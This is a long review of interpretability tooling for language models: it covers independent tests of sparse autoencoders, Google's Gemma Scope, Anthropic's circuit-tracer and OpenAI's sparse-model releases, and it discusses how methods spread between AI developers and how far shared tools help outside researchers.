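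The two groups also cooperate. Goodfire sponsored an interpretability workshop at Northeastern in August 2025 where the NDIF team demonstrated its tools. Earlier that year, Bau and Goodfire's Tom McGrath were among the researchers who urged the US government to make interpretability a priority. Neither NDIF nor Goodfire's system can provide access to the internals of a closed model without its owner's help.

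## Independent tests of released sparse autoencoders

Testing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is much cheaper than training a suite of them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope suite using generated texts that cost less than $0.00006 each. At that price, 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts cost under $5. Because Google had published the SAEs' weights, outside researchers could check whether SAEs do anything useful that simpler methods can't. Many of the results were unfavourable, and Google DeepMind has cut back its research on SAEs.

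### SAEBench and linear probes

In 2025 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, which runs eight evaluations on SAEs. One covers the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. The others measure how easy the features are to explain, how often absorption occurs, how well a few features classify text, and how cleanly researchers can change, remove or separate concepts by editing features. The team ran SAEBench on over 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on the other evaluations.

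SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so the best of them could still be worse than a method that doesn't use SAEs. It also isn't fully independent of the toolmakers. Its contributors included Lin, Bloom and Chanin, who have worked on Neuronpedia and SAELens, and Conmy, McDougall and Nanda of Google DeepMind.

For classification, the obvious competitor is a linear probe, which works on the raw activation h. It computes

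score = w · h + b

and learns w and b from labelled texts. An SAE probe does the same with a few of the SAE's features in place of h. This might help when labels are scarce or unreliable, because features that already correspond to concepts leave the classifier less room to fit accidents in the data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They made classification harder in four ways: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes outperformed the other methods on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve results.

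Other studies have reported better results for SAE classifiers, which may be partly due to the baseline used for comparison. An SAE classifier can use a feature's highest value anywhere in a text, while a simple probe often uses only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount that the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues used probes that learn which tokens to weigh most. The studies also differ in data, features and classifiers, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

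### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds. An SAE probe with a single feature did poorly. SAE probes with more features did well on familiar kinds of request but generalised less well than linear probes. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap with linear probes.

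Seven of the eight people who reported these results had also co-written the Gemma Scope paper, so they had good reason to hope for a different outcome. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

That distinction probably explains why a second suite followed nine months later. The team had largely stopped looking for better kinds of SAE, but outside researchers were still using the old ones, which didn't fit Gemma 3. Gemma Scope 2 also relied less on ordinary SAEs, since it added transcoders at every layer, and its SAEs for chat models had extra training on chat data. Self-interest may also have played a part, since a company gives up little by releasing a tool it no longer expects to bring an advantage.

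### Detection and steering in AxBench

AxBench compares how well SAEs and simpler methods recognise a concept in text and make a model write about it. The concepts came from descriptions a language model had written for Gemma Scope features. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

For detection, each method had to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The test included hard cases in which a related word has another meaning, as a text about savings banks would be for a concept about riverbanks. One of the competing methods, difference-in-means, needs only two averages:

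w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

The dot product of a concept's vector w and an activation h measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept, and adding a multiple of w to h steers the model. Methods of this kind did best at detection, and SAEs weren't competitive.

For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it toward a concept. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

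3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by filling the text with the concept and ignoring the instruction. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, worked best, and finetuning came second. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means here as well.

The comparison was uneven, because difference-in-means and similar methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE had only a description. Wu and colleagues see such small datasets as a practical alternative to SAEs, which is fair when the user already knows the concept. But a bad description counts against an SAE even if its feature is good. Suppose a feature fires only on baseball and its label says "sports". The SAE will then miss every text about tennis. (Wu and colleagues also had an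 interest in the outcome, since they introduced one of the more successful methods, ReFT-r1, in the same paper.)

### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept Google's SAEs but replaced the descriptions. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features that matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". A feature counted as present in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens. They scored each match with

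2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN).

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature catches, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it fires on. With c = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen set c according to how common each tag is, to make scores comparable across tags. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10. If 100 of 10,000 posts are tagged as baseball, a feature that catches 80 of them and fires on 20 other posts has an ordinary F1 of 0.80 and an adjusted score of 0.42.

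Jørgensen and Hansen dropped rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature from 20 possible values. The SAEs now came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method that Wu and colleagues had tested, but still didn't match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen find the comparison with prompting a little unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but they accept that it matters for most practical uses.

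The reply shows that some Gemma Scope features steer well, but it may not show that a typical feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best matches from a very large number of features, while Wu and colleagues sampled theirs. The new method also needs labelled posts, and anyone with such posts could compute a difference-in-means direction without an SAE.

The reply helps narrow down what went wrong. AxBench used the SAEs that Neuronpedia had already labelled. These have many active features per token, and earlier research had suggested that such SAEs steer poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that both these and sparser SAEs can work, which makes the labels and the choice of features more likely causes.

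A different benchmark again favoured simple directions. In CLaS-Bench, which Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in one of 32 languages and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Difference-in-means steering beat an English prompt when applied to raw activations (84.5 against 67.7), but not when applied to SAE features (42.3). Part of the gap between raw activations and SAE features may come from the choice of layer, because SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers.

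### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

An SAE could fail at these tasks and still have found the concepts that a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined the opposite possibility, that an SAE could score well without having found them.

The researchers started with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real models. All four designs they tested now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

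TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, the set of artificial features that Lin and colleagues announced as part of SAELens, but its advantage didn't carry over to real activations. The result therefore may not count against Google's suites, which use JumpReLU.

To test SAEs on a real model, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three handicapped versions:

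- In the frozen decoder version, each feature keeps a random direction, and training only determines when it fires.
- In the frozen encoder version, each feature reads the activation along a random direction, and training sets its threshold and the direction it writes.
- In the soft-frozen version, each feature's direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

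If a test measures whether an SAE has learned a model's concepts, the normal SAE should beat these versions easily. One of the tests checks whether a single feature can classify texts, for example by a person's profession. Korznikov and colleagues trained a normal SAE and a version with its decoder frozen at random directions on the same 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran labelled texts through both and calculated each feature's average value on texts with and without the labelled property. From each SAE they took the feature with the largest difference and trained a classifier on that feature alone. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. With the JumpReLU design, the normal SAE reached 0.704 and the frozen decoder version 0.702.

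Each SAE had 73,728 features, so a few will track almost any property by chance. The handicapped SAE is also only partly random. It has learned when to fire, and this test uses only that information.

The results for the BatchTopK design were more mixed:

| | Normal | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Classification with one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
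| Classification with five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether replacing some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features from each SAE and predict from the descriptions which texts activate them. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the normal SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

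Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline comes close on every test. The frozen decoder comes close at classification with one feature but falls well behind at causal editing, and the soft-frozen version does the reverse. Across two designs and three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature classification and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30.

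The soft-frozen version can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can align with a real concept much better than a random direction typically would. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to the new direction to 0.31. With this stricter limit, the score for causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the score for one-feature classification fell from 0.659 to 0.637. Because these drops are small, the main objection to the tests still holds.

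Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not SAEs as such. Their results also don't measure the quality of Google's SAEs, which were trained on at least eight times as many tokens. The researchers had to train their own SAEs because no released suite includes partly random versions for comparison. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single A100 GPU, which many university groups could afford.

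Even a successful edit may be weak evidence of how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is the sum of the second and third numbers in an activation. One input gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Suppose a researcher finds the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies only that part of the first activation into the second. The second activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output changes to 1, as the researcher hoped. But the edit worked by changing the second number, which was 0 for both inputs and so contributed nothing to either original output.

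### Uses the tests don't cover

Nearly all these tests start from a concept that someone has already named. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using a well-tuned probe to detect a known concept, and trying a simple activation direction first when controlling a model. They find SAEs more compelling when researchers don't yet know what to look for, or want to reuse the same features for many questions. One study they survey makes this case in its title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

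This defence is reasonable but harder to test. Google DeepMind's team found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing misleading patterns in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also had some success with this, then got similar results from simple methods without SAEs. A feature found by exploration can also suggest the wrong hypothesis. Researchers have challenged the labels of apparent reasoning features by adding cue phrases to texts, or by rewording texts without changing their meaning. Such a feature may respond to phrases that usually accompany reasoning rather than to reasoning itself. Descriptions from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can also be false and need checking.

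Better training might also improve the results, but the gains so far depend heavily on the conditions, and nobody knows the right settings for a real language model. In one experiment with 128 artificial features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features at a time and 23.4% when it kept 50. A newer method, which adjusts how often groups of features fire, recovered all of them when its assumed frequencies were right and 3.9% when they were wrong.

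Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims: that an SAE recovers the right features, that people can interpret them, that the model computes with them, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. Measured usefulness also depends on the prompt. When researchers strengthened sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B, the model's F1 score at classifying film reviews rose by 37.2 points with one prompt and by 3.0 with another that already worked well.

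It is also unclear how much of the poor performance comes from SAEs themselves and how much from how researchers select features or steer with them. To find out, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing different SAEs with the same selection rules and steering methods, alongside simple baselines given the same labels and tuning effort.

### How faults and corrections spread

If one group finds a fault in SAEs that many people use, all of them benefit. For example, Delisle and Tan found that ordinary error figures make Gemma Scope 2 look better than it is, and this affects any study that relies on those figures. Similarly, after outside researchers described feature absorption, SAEBench made it a standard test, and Google DeepMind trained its second suite with a method meant to reduce it. If every laboratory had kept its SAEs private, each would have had to find these problems for itself.

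A fault in a shared tool can also affect many studies. The clearest case here is probably the feature labels behind AxBench. A language model wrote the labels, Neuronpedia published them, and Wu and colleagues turned them into test concepts. If Jørgensen and Hansen are right, poor labels made the SAEs look worse than they were. Other researchers had already started to build on the result. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, cite AxBench among the negative findings that motivated their study. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gap between SAEs and prompting the labels caused, but SAEs lost to prompting even without them, so the fault probably affected the size of the gap more than the ranking.

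The labels may share a more basic flaw. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that the usual method assumes every feature has a meaning that can be read from the texts where it fires. They used only the weights to find which output tokens each feature promotes. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, an average of about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, though the exact share depends on the cut-offs they chose. When they switched off such features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the score of the token that each promoted most changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable features without a coherent group. Those other features may have other effects, such as directing attention. But a public browser gives both kinds the same sort of label, so users can't tell them apart by label alone.

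Because Gemma Scope is convenient, the evidence also comes mostly from one family of models. Five groups (Kantamneni et al., Wu et al., Jørgensen et al., Korznikov et al. and Liu et al.) tested SAEs on Gemma 2, and three of them repeated at least part of their work on a Llama model. AxBench and the reply to it used only Gemma 2, so the dispute over labels could turn out differently on another model.

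## How methods spread between developers, and what was held back

Competing developers have adopted each other's interpretability methods within months of publication, and in one case within weeks, but they have hardly shared tools trained on closed models.

### Four methods and who adopted them

OpenAI published its work on TopK in June 2024. Gao and colleagues credited the rule to a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, so their main contribution was making it work for very large SAEs. By July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had trained their own TopK SAEs to compare with JumpReLU. They followed OpenAI's paper, including its extra loss term for inactive features, but worked in JAX, Google's own programming library, and replaced the exact search for the k largest values with a faster approximate one. OpenMOSS followed in October with Llama Scope (He et al.), citing OpenAI's results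 in favour of TopK. Meta and Alibaba adopted it later. Each of these developers seems to have needed only the paper to use the method. OpenAI had also released SAEs for GPT-2 Small, but these were no use to anyone studying Gemma, Llama or Qwen.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU SAEs in July 2024. They took the JumpReLU function from a 2019 paper by Erichson and colleagues and added a way to train the thresholds. Their paper includes pseudocode, an outline of the program that others can rewrite in their own software. OpenMOSS used JumpReLU in October 2024 to convert its finished TopK SAEs, and Anthropic used it in 2025 for cross-layer transcoders. Both probably worked from the DeepMind paper, whereas the researchers who tested Gemma Scope used Google's trained JumpReLU SAEs directly.

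Transcoders spread less directly. Dunefsky and colleagues, two of whom were at Yale and Columbia, published their paper and code in 2024. They note that two other groups had already proposed the idea without exploring it. One of those groups was at Anthropic, which later developed the cross-layer version. Google DeepMind included a set of transcoders in the first Gemma Scope, and Anthropic's fellows used that set for circuit-tracer's first Gemma graphs. This is the clearest case of one frontier laboratory's project relying on another's trained artefact. In December 2025, Google released cross-layer transcoders, and its announcement links to Anthropic's paper. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how the company also worked from that paper to train cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small.

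Bussmann and colleagues published Matryoshka training for SAEs in March 2025. They adapted the nesting from an earlier method for ordinary embedding vectors, borrowed OpenAI's extra loss term, and ran their largest tests on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind adopted the method for Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, again citing the paper and training its own SAEs.

Google adopted transcoders and Matryoshka training quickly, but this is limited evidence that methods spread easily between developers, because Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda co-wrote the papers on both. He also co-wrote the JumpReLU paper.

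### OpenAI's releases

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. OpenAI published all the explanations, a viewer, and code for explaining and scoring neurons. The code ran on models in OpenAI's API, so others had to pay OpenAI to use the method on new neurons. Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia with this data and code.

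On 12 March 2024, OpenAI announced *Transformer Debugger*, a program for investigating small language models. A user could ask why a model chose one token over another, or why an attention head attended to a particular earlier token. The program identified the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed, and showed automatically generated explanations of them. The user could then change these components and see the effect without writing code. Anthropic's circuit-tracer, released 14 months later, does a similar job with transcoders.

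The SAEs followed on 6 June. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) lists a paper, code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a feature viewer. The viewer shows features of both GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, but the GPT-4 SAE isn't listed. The description of the code repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, also mentions only SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Outsiders can therefore read passages that activate a GPT-4 feature, but they can't test the feature on new text or check how well the SAE reconstructs an activation.

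OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens, five times as many as Google used for most Gemma Scope SAEs. If released, the SAE's weights would have been of little use without GPT-4's activations. They would also have revealed how many numbers each activation contains, which OpenAI has not published.

The models in OpenAI's most complete release, in November 2025, had almost no commercial value. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, setting most weights to zero after every training step and keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. In an ordinary model, each neuron has thousands of connections, and even a simple task can involve a large part of the network.

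The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit in the model that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP detects the opening mark and its type, and a single attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

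The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how to close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model recognises a nested list, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so it misses the nesting. As predicted, the real model failed on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that findings from a sparse model can sometimes apply to other models.

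OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet." Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. The paper suggests extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models instead, but that approach has only preliminary results so far.

OpenAI released the weights and circuits of every sparse model in the paper, with code for viewing the circuits. The download page for one of them, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists 0.4 billion parameters and 1,309 downloads in a month. Neuronpedia and OpenAI also made an online viewer for this family of models, which Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) dates to February 2026. The viewer covers only the MLPs. When Lin and colleagues announced it in April, they warned that nobody had fully validated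 it and advised caution in using it for research.

Outside researchers have already used the weights for more detailed work, which would not have been possible with a viewer alone. For the Weightpedia project, two of them set one weight at a time to zero, measured how much the model's predictions changed on many texts, and looked for a simple rule for when the weight mattered. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which came out of that project, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

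### People, notes and shared software

Some methods may have spread because researchers moved between companies. Callum McDougall co-wrote Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* and then led the paper on Gemma Scope 2, which adopted Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. Google could have learned the method from Anthropic's detailed paper even without his move.

Researchers can also pass on experience without changing jobs. William Saunders writes in *William S's Shortform* that he developed the method behind OpenAI's neuron explanations and managed the team of four that made Transformer Debugger. Lin credits him with informally advising Neuronpedia when it started in 2023, while he still worked at OpenAI, which he left in February 2024. Researchers at rival companies also talk to each other. In OpenAI's paper on neuron explanations, Bills and colleagues thank Anthropic's interpretability team for discussions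 and feedback.

Fellowships make this kind of contact more regular. The fellows who wrote circuit-tracer could ask their mentors at Anthropic about practical details that papers usually leave out. MATS, an independent research programme, also pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier laboratories.

Anthropic also publishes informal notes, such as *Circuits Updates* (2024), which asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind retrained Gated SAEs, Google's earlier design, with a sparsity penalty that Anthropic researchers had described in one of these notes in April 2024. With this penalty, they no longer had to restart inactive features during training.

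Shared software saves people from rewriting programs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a library that Nanda originally developed, as a key tool for reading and changing activations. OpenAI's example code for its GPT-2 SAEs depends on TransformerLens, so a frontier laboratory relied on an outsider's free tool when it released its own. Common formats, such as the one in SAELens, make finished artefacts easier to reuse, and Neuronpedia's export tools let one group load another's feature data into a private copy of the site.

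### Joint work and parallel publication

Developers often publish similar work without cooperating. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI announced a similar result for GPT-4 a few weeks later, as Willison pointed out at the time in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. OpenAI's researchers did learn from Anthropic's paper. Only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest SAE ever fired, compared with about 15 million of the 16 million in OpenAI's. But each company paid to train a huge SAE for its own closed model, and neither released its SAE.

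In joint work, the groups divide the labour before publication. The best example is the circuit study of August 2025, which included contributions from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. OpenAI also developed its viewer for sparse models with Neuronpedia, and Anthropic worked with Decode Research on circuit-tracer. The fellows working on circuit-tracer could download Google's transcoders, so Google wasn't a partner. All these projects used models whose weights are public.

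The table compares the releases. A dash means that an entry is unconfirmed.

| Release | Code | Trained artefacts | Hosted access | Licence | Closed-model equivalent shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, neuron explanations (2023) | Yes | None, but all explanations | Viewer | – | No |
| OpenAI, debugger and SAEs (2024) | Yes | SAEs for GPT-2 Small | Viewer | MIT | GPT-4 features, in viewer only |
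| OpenAI, weight-sparse models (2025) | Yes | Models and circuits | Neuronpedia | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Google, Gemma Scope 1 and 2 (2024, 2025) | Pseudocode for JumpReLU | SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders | Neuronpedia | CC BY 4.0 | No |
| Anthropic, circuit-tracer (2025) | Yes | Transcoders for Qwen3 | Neuronpedia | MIT | Example graphs only |
| Anthropic, NLAs and Jacobian lens (2026) | Yes | Four NLA pairs, fitted lenses | Neuronpedia | MIT for fitted lenses | No |
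| Alibaba, Qwen-Scope (2026) | Loads in SAELens | SAEs | Neuronpedia, Hugging Face | Qwen licence, with use restrictions | No |
| Meta, transcoders (2025) | Loads in circuit-tracer | Transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | No |
| OpenMOSS, Llama Scope 1 and 2 (2024, 2026) | Yes | SAEs, transcoders, attention units | Neuronpedia | – | Not applicable |
| Goodfire, Llama SAEs | – | SAEs for two models | Ember, its own service | – | Not applicable |
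| Decode Research, Neuronpedia and SAELens | Yes | Feature pages and labels | Yes | MIT | Not applicable |
| NDIF, NNsight | Yes | None | Yes, with a US affiliation or collaborator | MIT | Not applicable |

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown some results for their closed models, but outsiders can only look at those results. They would need OpenAI's help to test a GPT-4 feature, or Anthropic's to make a new graph for Claude.

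### Motives

Developers usually present these releases as help for safety research. Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 mentions auditing AI agents and finding defences against jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it hoped circuit-tracer would make it easier for more people to study language models. These may well be real reasons, but such statements are easy to make, so what the companies chose to release is better evidence of their motives.

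The hypothesis that companies want outside testing has the most support. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped other researchers would find ways to write better explanations, and it released the sparse models to make its results easier to replicate. Anthropic likewise hoped that others would extend circuit-tracer. Outsiders found real faults using what these companies released. But the companies have not allowed the same tests on the closed models that most of their customers use, where a fault would matter more.

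The hypothesis that companies release tools to promote their own open models fits Google and Alibaba but not OpenAI. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and hardly anyone would build a product on a small model trained only on Python code. The 2023 code sent some users to OpenAI's paid API, but they probably brought in negligible income. Alibaba uses its SAEs in product development, which explains why it trained them but not why it released them.

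Some evidence also suggests that developers share their work partly to recruit. The Anthropic update that shared preliminary results in April 2024 also advertised jobs in interpretability and described the field as small. In a small field, many readers of such notes are potential applicants. But notes and papers would be enough to attract them, so recruitment alone seems unlikely to explain why Google trained a suite as large as Gemma Scope 2.

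Google's release of SAEs is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that a company will pay for a public good. Google trained SAEs at every layer of several models, largely for other people to use. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 Small SAEs while developing the method it used on GPT-4, so releasing them cost almost nothing extra.

### Who pays and who can stop

Companies have paid to train most of the large artefacts, while charities and the US government pay for much of the hosting. Google's demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 and OpenAI's viewer for sparse models both run on Neuronpedia. Its home page lists Anthropic as a supporter but not Google or OpenAI, although those two companies may have helped in other ways.

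Most people who download a tool probably contribute nothing in return, which does little harm when the tool is code or weights. Outside researchers generally publish their methods, and frontier laboratories can also free-ride by applying them to closed models without telling anyone. Google's use of Matryoshka training became public because Google released the SAEs. If it had used the method only on Gemini, outsiders might never have known.

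Open licences let users copy and change these tools, but none of the releases appears to oblige a developer to maintain its tools or make new ones for its next model. According to Ecosyste.ms, as of the spring of 2025 Transformer Debugger's code had last been changed on 4 June 2024, less than three months after its release. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team that built it, left OpenAI the month before that change. Their departure may be the reason the updates stopped, though companies often stop maintaining research code anyway. By the spring of 2025 there were 244 copies of the repository on GitHub, so the program is unlikely to disappear. But copying an SAE suite doesn't update it for new models. If Google decided not to make a third suite, researchers would have to train their own for later Gemma models or keep studying the older models.

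## Whether shared tools narrow the gap with frontier laboratories

Outside researchers depend on frontier laboratories for many of their tools, but they may still be better off than they were without those tools. Compared with a laboratory's own staff, they get new methods later, study smaller models, have fewer GPUs, and can't see inside closed models such as Claude. Free tools have helped a lot with the delay in getting new methods, but hardly at all with access to closed models.

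### How long outsiders wait

Anthropic published its circuit-tracing paper in March 2025 and released the free library on 29 May, so outsiders waited about two months for it. They waited closer to five months for the full method. By August the library also supported cross-layer transcoders, the design Anthropic preferred, and Lindsey and colleagues had released several trained ones.

Anthropic's two 2026 tools came out with their papers or within days of them. When the company published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, readers could already view Jacobian lens results for open models on Neuronpedia. Anthropic may have become more willing to share, but these tools also needed less preparation. Fitting a lens takes only a set of ordinary prompts, and Neuronpedia already had a website and servers to show the results.

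Outsiders waited longer when no laboratory released a tool. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues mentioned a method for extending attribution graphs to attention that nobody had yet reproduced on an open model. Neuronpedia has offered attention graphs since April 2026, but they use a different method, from OpenMOSS. Trained artefacts can also come out long after the models they are for. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and the artefacts for it, Gemma Scope 2, nine months later.

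These figures probably understate the delay, because a laboratory can use a method privately for months before writing about it, and outsiders can't measure that period.

### Which models outsiders can inspect

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. That gap is short, but most free interpretability tools don't cover the best open models.

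| Tool | Largest model covered | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer | Several families | 14 billion |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion |
| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion |
| Jacobian lenses on Neuronpedia, July 2026 | A Llama model | 70 billion |
| NDIF | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion |
| vLLM-Lens | Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion |

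The tools that come with features or produce descriptions only cover models with up to 70 billion parameters. NDIF and vLLM-Lens work with much larger models, but they return activations, which the researcher still has to interpret.

Llama 3.3 70B was not the most capable model even when it came out in December 2024, and it was 17 months old when Anthropic released a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for it. Anyone using the largest public NLA is therefore studying a model well over a year behind the frontier, however capable the best open models are. The Jacobian lens may narrow this gap, since the paper's outside reviewer quickly fitted a rough one for a much larger Qwen model.

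### What more computing would buy

Small experiments now cost outsiders almost nothing. A student can make an attribution graph on Neuronpedia without owning a GPU. Larger models are still expensive to study, even with free code. Goodfire says a useful sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a smaller model takes tens of millions of tokens of data, but its SAE for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking needed 3 billion. That is roughly a hundred times as many activations, each from a model that is much more expensive to run.

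Cross-layer transcoders scale especially badly. A CLT needs a separate output matrix for every pair of a layer it reads from and a layer it writes to. A model with n layers therefore needs

n(n + 1)/2

output matrices, compared with n for per-layer transcoders (PLTs). For the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, that is 351 matrices instead of 26. For a model with 64 layers, it is 2,080 instead of 64. A group with one GPU can also train PLTs a few layers at a time, while a CLT has to train all its layers together.

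Laboratories have shared some ways to save memory. Adam, the standard method for updating a network's parameters, keeps two running averages for each parameter. If a parameter takes two bytes and each average takes four, a transcoder with a billion parameters needs 2 GB for the parameters and 8 GB for the averages. Lindsey and colleagues had some success dropping one of the averages, which would save 4 GB in this example, but they were still testing it. Advice like this can save a university group weeks of trial and error, though the group is still limited by how many GPUs it has.

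### Whether free tools lead to more discoveries

Anthropic argues that understanding of AI models lags far behind their capabilities and that free tools let more people work on the problem. When it released circuit-tracer, it also published attribution graphs that its own researchers hadn't analysed and invited others to study them. A computer can make a graph in minutes, but a person needs much longer to interpret it, so extra people could help a lot.

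Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire compare interpretability to biology in their part of the joint study of August 2025. They argue that the field's tools, its "microscopes", are imperfect but already good enough for researchers to answer many important questions. If they are right, progress depends less on improving transcoders than on how many people use the existing ones and how well those people choose their questions.

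Interpretability research has clearly become easier to start. Neuronpedia's users made thousands of graphs within months, and NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or its library. Discoveries are harder to count. Zhao and colleagues at Meta made a discovery about a model when they used circuit-tracer to find and repair errors in its reasoning, but much of the best outside work has been about the tools. Delisle and Tan found a fault in a standard error measure, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random SAEs can pass some common tests.

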